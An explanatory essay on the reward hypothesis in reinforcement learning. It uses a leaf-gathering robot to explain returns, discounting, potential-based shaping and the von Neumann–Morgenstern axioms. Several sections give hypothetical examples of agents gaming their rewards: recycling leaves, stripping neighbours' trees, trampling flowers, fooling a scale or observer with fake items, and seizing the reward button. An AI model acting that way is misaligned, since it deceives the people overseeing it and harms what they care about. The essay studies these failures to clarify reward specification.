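# The reward hypothesis: can a single number express what we want an agent to do?

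## What does the reward hypothesis claim?

The reward hypothesis claims that every goal amounts to making the sum of a single series of numbers, called rewards and received step by step, as large as possible on average. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed it in 2004, and much of the field now takes it for granted. Whether it holds matters to people who build learning systems, because they have to turn what they want into rewards and can't use this method to ask for anything that rewards can't express.

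### Reinforcement learning on a lawn

Suppose a gardener wants a robot to gather the leaves on a lawn into a basket. Reinforcement learning treats this job as a loop. At each step, the robot has a description of the current situation, called the state, which includes where it is, where the leaves are, whether its gripper holds one, and how full the basket is. It then takes an action, such as rolling forward or opening the gripper. The situation changes, partly because of the action and partly because of chance events such as wind, and the robot receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. A simple one for this task gives 1 whenever a leaf drops into the basket and 0 at every other step. The agent is the robot, or strictly the program that runs it, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The agent learns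 by changing its policy based on the rewards it receives.

Reward is a technical term here and need not be linked to pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion of this point between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. An athlete may put up with pain in training for a later achievement, so sensation and reward can differ. Sutton and Haas did not fully agree on how the two are related.

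What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. With γ = 1 a leaf next week is worth as much as a leaf now.

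The discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the lawn has three leaves. If the robot carries the leaves over one at a time and drops them in at steps 4, 8 and 12, the return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹¹, or about 1.52. If it rakes them together and drops them in at steps 8, 9 and 10, the return is about 1.30. Raking clears the lawn sooner, but carrying the leaves one at a time has the higher return because one leaf arrives early. With γ = 1, both policies have a return of 3. Choosing a discount factor is therefore part of specifying what the gardener wants, though she may not realize it.

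The history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, and a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. A reward of 1 for each leaf that drops in is Markov, but a bonus for clearing the north side before the south side is Markov only if the state records which side came first. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give several reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. They are standard in reinforcement learning, and they fit the way economists and biologists think of reward, as the immediate worth of a state of affairs. A reward that may depend on the whole history is also a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

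### Sutton's sentence, phrase by phrase

Sutton's sentence claims that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as the maximization of an expected value, namely that of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is called reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces this statement to a web note that Sutton wrote in 2004, the textbook he wrote with Andrew Barto, and a lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* credit Sutton in 2004 and Littman in 2017, while *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) dates Littman's contribution to 2015. *Three Dogmas* adds that Sutton's claim began as a way to organise thinking about goals, and that researchers now often treat it as a presupposition.

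"Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase in the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues take it to mean that, for any goal, there is a reward function and a discount under which one policy scores at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as preferable given the goal. This reading doesn't require people with goals to have a number in mind. In the textbook passage that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote, "maximization" means that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

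"Expected value" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the simple leaf reward without discounting, ten leaves for certain and an even chance of twenty or none are equally good. A gardener who dislikes gambles needs a different reward, for instance one that gives less per leaf as the basket fills. That works here because the state shows how full the basket is. Littman raised the concern that a cumulative reward may fail to capture aversion to risk or a wish for varied behaviour, according to notes on his lecture in *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022). He also observed that single-minded pursuit of a goal is not characteristic of good people.

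"Cumulative sum" means that rewards from different steps simply add. A gain at one step can offset a loss at another, and apart from discounting it makes no difference how the rewards are spread over time. Several kinds of sum are in use, and Bowling and colleagues cover them together by letting the discount factor vary with what happens at each step. The value of a policy over n steps is then the expected value of

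r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + (γ₁γ₂…γₙ₋₁)rₙ

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γᵢ the discount attached to that step. A constant factor below 1 gives the formula for the return above. A factor of 1 throughout gives a plain total. A factor of 0 cuts off everything after it, which accommodates tasks that come in separate rounds, like games of chess. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its value is never lower. This lets the definition cover jobs that end and jobs that go on for ever.

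"Scalar" means a single number rather than a list. If the robot can break flowerpots as well as gather leaves, the reward function has to put both on one scale. If breaking a pot subtracts 5, it exactly cancels the reward for five leaves dropped in at the same moment. "Received" means that the number reaches the agent, either because the agent can work it out from what it observes or because somebody outside supplies it.

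In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until we say which preferences over behaviour it stands for. They compare reward to the syntax of a language (its forms and the rules for combining them) and the preferences to its semantics (what the forms mean). Two quite different reward functions can then stand for the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can mean the same thing.

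The basket task gives an example of this. Littman's lecture covered two usual ways of rewarding a goal: give 1 on reaching it and 0 otherwise, or give −1 for every step until then. Let the goal be an empty lawn and let γ be 0.9. If the last leaf goes into the basket at step T, the first return is 0.9 to the power T − 1, and the second is −10 + 10 × 0.9 to the power T. The second return is therefore always nine times the first, minus ten. Multiplying returns by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order, or the order of their averages when chance is involved, so the two reward functions rank all policies alike. With γ = 1, the rankings can differ. The goal reward then ignores how long the job takes, and the average total penalty is infinite if there is any chance of the robot getting stuck for good. Littman raised both drawbacks in the lecture.

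### Why so much hangs on it

The hypothesis would be a technical remark about one method if it did not combine with an old definition. John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues spell out what follows if one accepts both claims. Intelligence is whatever computation it takes to achieve goals; every goal is a matter of maximising some reward; so a program that could learn to maximise any reward, in any environment, would have all the intelligence there is to have. To build AI it would be enough to solve reinforcement learning. They suggest that the implication may run the other way as well, since a system able to achieve every goal would be maximising expected reward at least implicitly, whatever its makers had in mind. (A related hypothesis from 2021, under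 the slogan "reward is enough", concerns intelligence and its abilities directly.)

Sutton holds both premises. In an interview on AIhub, he calls intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The argument looks valid, but people treat McCarthy's premise as more precise than it is. McCarthy was writing for lay readers, and he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on human intelligence. The conclusion is also only about ability. Somebody still has to choose the reward for a program that can maximise any reward, and the argument doesn't help with that choice.

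### Defining a task and expressing it

Littman made a similar point by adapting the proverb about fishing: give a man a need for fish and he will work out the rest. Abel, Dabney and colleagues study how to give somebody else a need through a thought experiment in which Alice, a designer, has a task in mind and constructs a reward function that gives Bob, a learning agent, an incentive to carry it out. They separate the task-definition question (what is a task?) from the task-expression question (which signal can convey any given task to Bob?), and propose reward as an answer to the second. Alice's task exists before any reward does, so one can ask whether the reward function conveys it correctly.

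Asking that precisely requires a definition of a task that doesn't mention reward. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" is too vague, because in a small grid with one goal square and one fire square, it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Abel and colleagues therefore use richer definitions. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, such as every policy that clears the lawn within an hour on average. It may be an ordering of policies, in which those that take half an hour are best, those that take an hour are second best, and the rest are equally bad. Or it may be an ordering of particular runs, so that Alice can prefer an afternoon when the flower bed survived to one when it didn't.

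Bowling and colleagues are uneasy about defining goals by policies. If the goal already specifies what to do in every state, little is left for intelligence to compute, which fits poorly with McCarthy's definition. They start instead from preferences between histories, without specifying an environment. The environment then limits which histories can occur, and the agent has to work out how to bring about the preferred ones. This seems the more natural way to describe a goal, since the gardener knows what sort of afternoon she would like but has no opinion about most of the robot's movements.

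On either account, the hypothesis can be proved or refuted. In their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) state it as the claim that for any task and any environment, some reward function realises the task in that environment. A reward function realises a task when the expected returns from the starting state are in the order the task demands. From here on, a goal is expressible if some reward function ranks policies exactly as the goal does.

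In ordinary speech, saying that a reward "expresses" what somebody wants can mean more than this. Three claims are easily confused: that a suitable reward function exists, that a person can write it down, and that an agent trained on it pursues the goal. The mathematics of expressibility concerns only the first. Abel and colleagues remark in passing that reward is "notoriously hard to specify", and they leave the dynamics of learning for later work.

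The answers can differ even in the lawn example. A suitable reward may well exist for the intended goal, which is what the gardener really wants. It could add points for each leaf cleared and subtract the right number for each plant crushed. The gardener may still be unable to write it, because she has never had to say how many cleared leaves would make up for a crushed dahlia. Even if she found the right numbers, a robot trained only in gardens where the basket stands by the gate might learn to carry leaves to the gate, and keep doing so after somebody moves the basket.

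It also matters whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent that does the maximising also holds the preferences, and objective when a designer holds them on the agent's behalf. "Objective" here does not mean correct. Whether a machine can hold a goal of its own is a further question. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 note in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal. Sutton proposes that the answer depends on how a system interacts with an observer, and that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour.

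With a subjective goal, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. The gardener's goal is objective. She has her own observations, which may include things the robot's do not. For example, from an upstairs window she can see leaves blowing into the neighbour's pond, which the robot's camera never shows. In Bowling and colleagues' version of this case, she works out the rewards from what she sees, applies the discount herself, and passes the robot only the resulting numbers.

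## What would an agent do if it were paid for putting leaves in a basket?

A robot that earns a point whenever a leaf drops into the basket scores highest by repeatedly putting leaves in and taking them out for as long as it runs. It doesn't need to clear the lawn. A small change to the reward removes this loophole but leaves others. A short calculation gives different results for rewards that a gardener could easily mistake for one another.

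Suppose the lawn has ten leaves and the basket is empty. The robot needs two steps to fetch a leaf and drop it in the basket. It also needs two steps to recycle a leaf, one to take it out and one to drop it back in. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.95 to the power t. The usual formula counts a reward at the first step in full, which would divide every return by 0.95 but leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose also that the robot follows the policy with the highest return, whether or not it would discover that policy in training.

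### Four rewards for the same job

Under the first reward, the robot earns 1 whenever a leaf enters the basket. If it gathers all ten leaves and stops, they drop in at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, and the return is

0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … + 0.95²⁰ ≈ 5.94

If the robot goes on to recycle leaves, taking one out at step 21, dropping it back at step 22 and never stopping, the series has no last term:

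0.95² + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁶ + … = 0.9025 ÷ (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 9.26

Heavier discounting never makes stopping the best choice, because it shrinks the extra reward from recycling but keeps it above zero. The robot doesn't need ten leaves, since fetching one and recycling it repeatedly also returns 9.26. Suppose instead that the leaves are further away and each takes four steps to fetch, while recycling still takes two. Fetching one leaf and recycling it then returns 8.35, while fetching all ten before recycling any returns only 5.02, so the best policy leaves nine leaves on the lawn.

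*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives an example of this loop in which a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can get the highest score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. The chapter suggests awarding one point for each clean square at each time step instead, following the general rule that a score should describe what one wants in the environment and not how one thinks the agent should behave. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a boat that earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The boat earns as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by going around the track.

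The equivalent remedy for the basket is to pay 1 per leaf in the basket at every step. A leaf that goes in at step t and stays there earns 20 × 0.95ᵗ in all, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … comes to 20. Gathering ten leaves and stopping therefore returns 118.8. If the robot instead keeps taking a leaf out and putting it back, the basket is one leaf short at every other step and the return drops to 115.3, so the robot does better to fill the basket quickly and then leave it alone.

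The gardener could also keep paying 1 for each leaf dropped in, and charge 1 for each leaf taken out. Taking a leaf out and putting it back then costs 1 at one step and earns 1 at the next, which is worth only 0.95 after discounting. Recycling for ever lowers the return from 5.94 to 5.76, so stopping is best again. This depends entirely on discounting. With γ = 1, the charge and the payment cancel, and the robot has no reason to prefer stopping to recycling.

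If the robot is penalized only for leaves it removes itself, it can leave the basket in the wind and be rewarded again for putting back the leaves that blow out. Subtracting 1 for every leaf that comes out, whatever the cause, removes that incentive. But then the robot loses 10 when the gardener tips a full basket onto the compost heap, so policies that keep her away from the basket score better. Rewarding the robot at each step for every leaf in the basket has the same drawback. The gardener could fix this by also counting leaves on the heap, if she thinks of it beforehand.

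Under the third reward, the robot gets nothing until the afternoon ends, say at step 30, and then 1 for each leaf in the basket. Ten leaves give a return of 10 × 0.95³⁰, or about 2.15. The return is the same if the robot idles for ten steps first, or repeatedly takes leaves out and puts them back, as long as all ten are in the basket at step 30.

This changes if the robot can decide when the afternoon ends. If it finishes after n leaves, the return is n × 0.95²ⁿ, which is 3.57 for nine leaves, 3.58 for ten and 3.56 for eleven. With ten leaves on the lawn, the robot completes the job. With twenty, it stops after ten, with the lawn half clear, because waiting for the eleventh leaf reduces the reward for the first ten by more than that leaf adds.

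The last reward is 1 if the basket holds at least ten leaves at step 30, and 0 otherwise. An agent gains nothing from an eleventh leaf and gets no credit for nine or fewer. Leaving out the discount, which is the same for everything at step 30, a policy that always brings in nine leaves scores 0. A policy that brings in ten leaves one time in ten, and none otherwise, scores 0.1 on average. The end count reverses this ranking, giving the first policy 9 and the second an average of 1.

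The returns below assume that recycling starts at step 21. In the last two rows, it stops at step 30 with all ten leaves back in the basket.

| Reward | Gather ten leaves and stop | Gather ten, then recycle |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per leaf entering | 5.94 | 9.26 |
| +1 per leaf entering, −1 per leaf leaving | 5.94 | 5.76 |
| +1 per leaf in the basket at every step | 118.8 | 115.3 |
| Count at step 30 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
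| 1 if at least ten at step 30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

### Adding hints without changing the goal

A robot learns slowly by trial and error when its reward comes only at the end. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it receives 0 every afternoon until it happens to bring in ten leaves, so it gets no sign that nine was close. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

An agent can end up pursuing the smaller rewards instead of the goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each forward move gives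 an extra 3. A move forward and a move back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, enough of these pairs will add up to more than 100.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a potential, written Φ, which can be any function that gives a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward, the bonus

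F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, Φ could rise by 3 with each move towards the goal. A backward move then subtracts the 3 that the forward move added.

To see why this is safe in general, add up the bonuses over three steps, counting the first in full:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the robot runs forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to make that term zero by setting Φ to zero in the final state. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started and not on its actions.

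*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the return of every whole run by Φ(s₀). The returns of all policies from the same start shift by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. Shaping therefore can't define a goal. If the gardener dropped the task reward and kept only the bonuses, every policy would have the same return. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy come out best.

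We can apply this to the end count by letting Φ be the number of leaves in the basket. The first leaf now brings a bonus of 0.95 immediately, whereas before the robot got no reward until step 30. With ten leaves in the basket, each step of doing nothing brings 0.95 × 10 − 10 = −0.5. Taking a leaf out brings 0.95 × 9 − 10 = −1.45, and putting it back brings 0.95 × 10 − 9 = 0.5. With the second step discounted, a robot that recycles a leaf gets −1.45 + 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.975, and a robot that leaves the basket alone gets the same total, −0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.975. At step 30 the robot receives its count of ten, and a final bonus of −10 cancels it, because the earlier bonuses have already rewarded the robot for those leaves.

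Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misstatement by pointing out that single steps in a loop can carry a positive bonus, as putting the leaf back does. Because the bonuses telescope, however, the agent can't raise its return by looping.

Charging for removals makes the gardener's reward almost a potential-based bonus. If the basket holds N leaves before a step and N′ after it, the reward is N′ − N and the bonus would be 0.95N′ − N. The reward is larger by 0.05N′, a twentieth of a point for each leaf in the basket at every step. The gardener's reward is therefore shaping plus one-twentieth of the second reward. Shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so the two repairs rank all policies identically, which is why the returns in the third row of the table are twenty times those in the second.

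Keeping the ranking doesn't guarantee faster learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its guess of how good each state is. The bonuses therefore save time if the potential is a good guess, but otherwise the learner has to correct it. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need for the robot to learn.

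Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava. One bonus rewarded agents for moving closer to the goal but did not penalise them for moving away. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares therefore earned about as much reward as reaching the goal, and agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs with this bonus. Agents learned the lava task faster with potential-based shaping than with no shaping when the potential was based on the shortest open path. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit on that task.

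Early in training, it also raised the share of episodes that ended with death in lava from 22.5% to 53.3% for agents with the wider of two fields of view. The potential was negative everywhere except in final states, where it was zero, so a step into lava earned a larger immediate bonus than the best step towards the goal. That advantage cancels out over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy, but an agent that is still training has only partly learned this.

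### What no count mentions

All four rewards count leaves in the basket and ignore the lawn, and that count can keep rising after the lawn is bare. Under the reward of 1 per leaf per step, an eleventh leaf dropped in at step 22 is worth 20 × 0.95²², or about 6.5, whether it comes from the grass, a low branch or the garden next door. We should therefore expect the robot to strip the trees it can reach and then move on to the neighbour's trees.

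Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*, describe the indoor version in a footnote, where a clever cleaning agent brings in a load of dirt each morning, quickly cleans it up and gets a good score. They add that the right thing to measure would be how clean the floor is, but that weighing the dirt is easier. Similarly, weighing the gardener's leaves takes only a scale under the basket, while checking the lawn takes a camera and some way of telling leaves from grass.

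Suppose she instead gives the robot a reward of −1 per step for each leaf on the lawn. Fetching leaves from next door no longer earns it anything. But pushing leaves into the neighbour's pond is now as good as putting them in the basket, and may be quicker. Over several autumns, felling the tree could be better still, since every leaf it sheds on the lawn lowers the robot's reward. Rewarding the result instead of the activity was good advice and removed the recycling problem, but she still doesn't know how much of the result she has to describe.

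The reward also omits the flowers, but trampling a dahlia doesn't change the count, unlike stripping leaves, which raises it when it shouldn't. Suppose the robot can fetch a leaf in two steps if it drives through the flower bed and in three if it goes around. Under the first reward, with recycling ruled out, gathering ten leaves returns 5.94 through the bed and 4.72 around it. Driving through returns 1.22 more, and the reward function has no penalty for crushing flowers to offset the difference. The flowers would survive under the same reward if the bed were off the robot's route.

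A single penalty of 2 for driving into the flower bed would be enough to make the robot go around it. Under the second reward, which counts every leaf at every step, returns are twenty times as large, so a penalty of 2 would make no difference and it would have to be about 26. The size of the penalty therefore has to be chosen with the rest of the reward in mind.

Researchers use the term side effects for changes like these, which an agent makes to its surroundings and the reward leaves out. The gridworlds that include the boat race also include a puzzle in which an agent has to push a box out of its way, either reversibly or irreversibly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this puzzle to test language models. The agent is meant to keep irreversible effects to a minimum, but one that only maximises the reward may ignore them.

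*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and causes a flood. Soares, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom. The program scores each possible action by how full the cauldron is expected to be afterwards, and picks one with a high score. The first problem is that the score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

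Soares quotes Russell on why this is dangerous. When a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. The flower bed shows why the word "often" is needed, since the omitted variable has to be one that the robot can trade for reward.

### Why a cap does not end the effort

An obvious response is to stop paying at ten leaves, as the fourth reward does. Once ten leaves are safely in the basket, the robot gains nothing by taking more from the garden next door. The cauldron score has the same form. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk from which Soares adapted the example, the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Soares points out that the broom doesn't get a point per bucket, so it seems to have no incentive to overfill the cauldron.

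The difficulty comes from maximising an expected value. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. The robot can't be certain it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, two leaves may be one torn leaf, or a gust may come before step 30. If it estimates its chance of success at 0.99 and can raise that to 0.999 by adding a few spare leaves, its expected return goes up by 0.009. Adding them is worthwhile whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 0.009.

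If the reward function has no penalty for effort, extra effort is worthwhile whenever it raises the expected reward. After adding spare leaves, the agent could add a lid, then build a fence round the basket. Raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to the expected reward. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero. Soares's broom, already 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full, still uses any spare resources to become slightly more certain. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Mickey's goal looked bounded, but in Soares's terms, maximizing its expectation made it open-ended.

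A penalty for effort does stop the checking. Suppose each step of checking subtracts 0.001 from the reward, and each tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes five steps. The first cut adds 0.009 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.005, so the robot makes it. The second would add only 0.0009 and subtract another 0.005, so the robot stops. With a penalty of 0.0001 per step, it would make the second cut and stop before the third. But the gardener has to choose the size of the penalty, and it covers only the harms she lists. If the quickest way to protect the basket from the wind is to pile uprooted shrubs around it, the robot loses no reward for uprooting them unless she listed that too.

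Discounting can penalize delay. If the robot receives its reward as soon as it declares the job done, another step of checking multiplies the reward by 0.95, and 0.999 × 0.95 is well below 0.99. The extra step would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above about 0.991. Here, though, the reward comes at a fixed time, so using the spare steps doesn't reduce it. Discounting also makes every shortcut more attractive, including the one through the flower bed.

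How far this goes depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can only roll, grip and release would soon run out of ways to improve its chances, and at worst the gardener would see some unnecessary activity around the basket. Soares has in mind a generally intelligent system that predicts well and searches a very wide range of actions. His argument is also about the policy that would score highest, which training may or may not produce.

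### Leaves and readings

All of these rewards depend on an accurate count of the leaves. In practice the robot gets its reward from a device, such as a scale under the basket. If a leaf weighs half a gram, the scale gives the same reading for ten leaves as for a 5-gram pebble.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that is meant to put one apricot on a plate. The agent has a video feed of the room, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. As long as putting a real apricot there is the only effective way to get the button pressed, an agent that learns to earn the reward also learns to deliver the apricot. But the agent may be able to fool the observer with fake apricots that are easier to produce. It might also take control of the button, alter the connection between the button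 and the signal it receives, or take over the signal itself. In all four cases, the agent can get the reward without putting a real apricot on the plate.

A version of this appears in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the designers reward an agent for the number of tomato plants that look watered. The agent can make all of them look watered by stepping onto a square with a bucket. *Intelligent Agents* defines success by the state of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, because otherwise an agent could do perfectly by deluding itself. That is the right definition, but it doesn't solve the engineering problem, because someone still has to observe the environment.

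The gardener can make cheating harder by adding a camera, looking into the basket herself, or subtracting points for pebbles. Each of these gives her a better reading, but the robot's reward still depends on a reading. If the robot can't reach the scale and has no pebbles nearby, the difference between leaves and readings may never matter. Arbital argues that it will matter for a sufficiently capable agent, which has more ways to produce the same signal.

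### Missing rewards and badly written ones

The gardener could have prevented recycling with a better reward, one that penalizes taking leaves out of the basket. This penalty depends only on leaves going in and out of the basket, which the original reward already had to detect. A better reward could also protect the flowers, provided the state describes the flower bed. The gardener doesn't need to choose the exact penalty for damaging a dahlia, because a wide range of penalties would lead the agent to go round the bed.

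The agent could also fill the basket with leaves picked from trees or taken from next door. Once in the basket, these look like any others, so a reward that depends only on the basket's contents can't exclude them. If the state records where each leaf came from, the reward can be given only for leaves that were on the lawn. Without that record, no Markov reward can express the goal.

The endless checking is harder to classify. A penalty for time and materials curbs it, and she can add penalties for any other excess she can name. But "fill the basket without going to absurd lengths" doesn't determine which of two policies is better when one is slightly more certain to fill the basket and the other takes slightly less trouble. She has no definite goal for a reward to express until she decides how much trouble extra certainty is worth.

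With the scale, a good reward may not exist. Abel and Ho observe that when an agent receives only a stream of observations, any goal it has must be about that stream. The gardener's goal is about leaves, but any reward that depends on the scale alone must be the same for ten leaves as for a 5-gram pebble, so she can't use it to express a preference for the leaves.

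## Which goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards?

Bowling and colleagues proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a sum of Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five conditions. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s. Those four guarantee that some reward exists, but it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible.

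### From Sutton's words to a mathematical question

Bowling and colleagues interpret Sutton's sentence through four assumptions. The first is that a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. The gardener compares single afternoons, but she also compares gambles, such as an even chance of a full basket or an empty one. Economists call these gambles lotteries. She has to compare them because, with the wind and any randomness in the robot's choices, a policy rarely leads to one history for certain. Below, A ≿ B means she finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means she is indifferent between them.

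The second assumption extends preferences from histories to policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its lottery over the histories so far is always at least as good. A robot can therefore spend the first half hour assembling a rake and still be following the better policy. This rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose two robots have filled their baskets and each keeps removing one leaf and putting it back forever, out of step, so that one basket holds ten leaves whenever the other holds nine. Neither robot stays ahead, so neither policy is at least as good as the other, even though the gardener knows at every step which basket she prefers. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge other ways to handle endless histories, and Abel and Ho describe this one as natural but "just one choice".

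The other two assumptions are the interpretations of "cumulative sum" and "well thought of" described earlier, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The remaining mathematical question is for which preferences a suitable reward and discount exist.

### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Completeness requires that, for any lotteries A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. The gardener satisfies it if she prefers ten leaves to nine and doesn't care whether they are oak or birch, since indifference counts as a judgment. She breaks it if she has no view on how five more leaves compare with an undamaged dahlia.

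Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. For example, somebody who prefers ten leaves to nine and nine to eight should also prefer ten to eight. Bowling and colleagues think that no coherent goal can involve a cycle of preferences, but a rule that sounds sensible can produce one. Suppose the gardener judges afternoons on leaves, flowers and quiet, and prefers whichever afternoon wins on two of the three. From best to worst, the afternoons rank Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday for leaves; Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday for flowers; and Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday for quiet. She then prefers Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and Wednesday to Monday. No reward can reproduce these preferences, because Monday's return would have to be higher than itself.

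Independence concerns mixtures. Let pA + (1 − p)C be a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axiom requires that, for any p between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

If the gardener prefers ten leaves to nine, she should still prefer ten when either choice carries a 50% risk of a washed-out afternoon instead. The washout is the same either way, so it gives her no reason to change her preference.

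People do change their minds in such cases. Suppose she prefers ten leaves for certain to an 80% chance of fifteen and otherwise none, but prefers a 20% chance of fifteen to a 25% chance of ten. The second choice is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of no leaves, so she violates the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais made such preferences famous in 1953. Disliking gambles is compatible with the axiom, so *Three Dogmas* goes too far when it concludes from these preferences that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. For example, if ten leaves are worth 10 to her and fifteen only 12, she prefers ten for certain to the 80% chance of fifteen (10 against 9.6), and the 25% chance of ten to the 20% chance of fifteen (2.5 against 2.4).

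Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. The gardener satisfies this if, say, she values five leaves for certain as much as a 60% chance of ten leaves and a 40% chance of none. Now let A be ten leaves, B five leaves, and C an afternoon on which the robot injures a child. If she would not accept any risk of C for five more leaves, no such p exists. When p is 1, the mixture is simply A, which she prefers to B, and at any lower p she prefers B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that preferences without continuity need an ordered list of rewards instead of one number.

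### A reward that always works

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. The function gives each history a number, and one lottery is at least as good as another when its average utility is at least as high. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates how to construct u. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0, though the choice of these two numbers is arbitrary. By continuity, each outcome in between has a break-even probability, which becomes its utility. With ten leaves as the best outcome and none as the worst, the gardener's five leaves have a utility of 0.6.

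A reward follows immediately. Write h for the history so far and h·t for the same history with the step t added at the end. Bowling and colleagues reward each step with the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with shaping bonuses. The expected return therefore ranks lotteries exactly as the gardener does. The four axioms are enough to guarantee that each goal satisfying them can be expressed by some reward.

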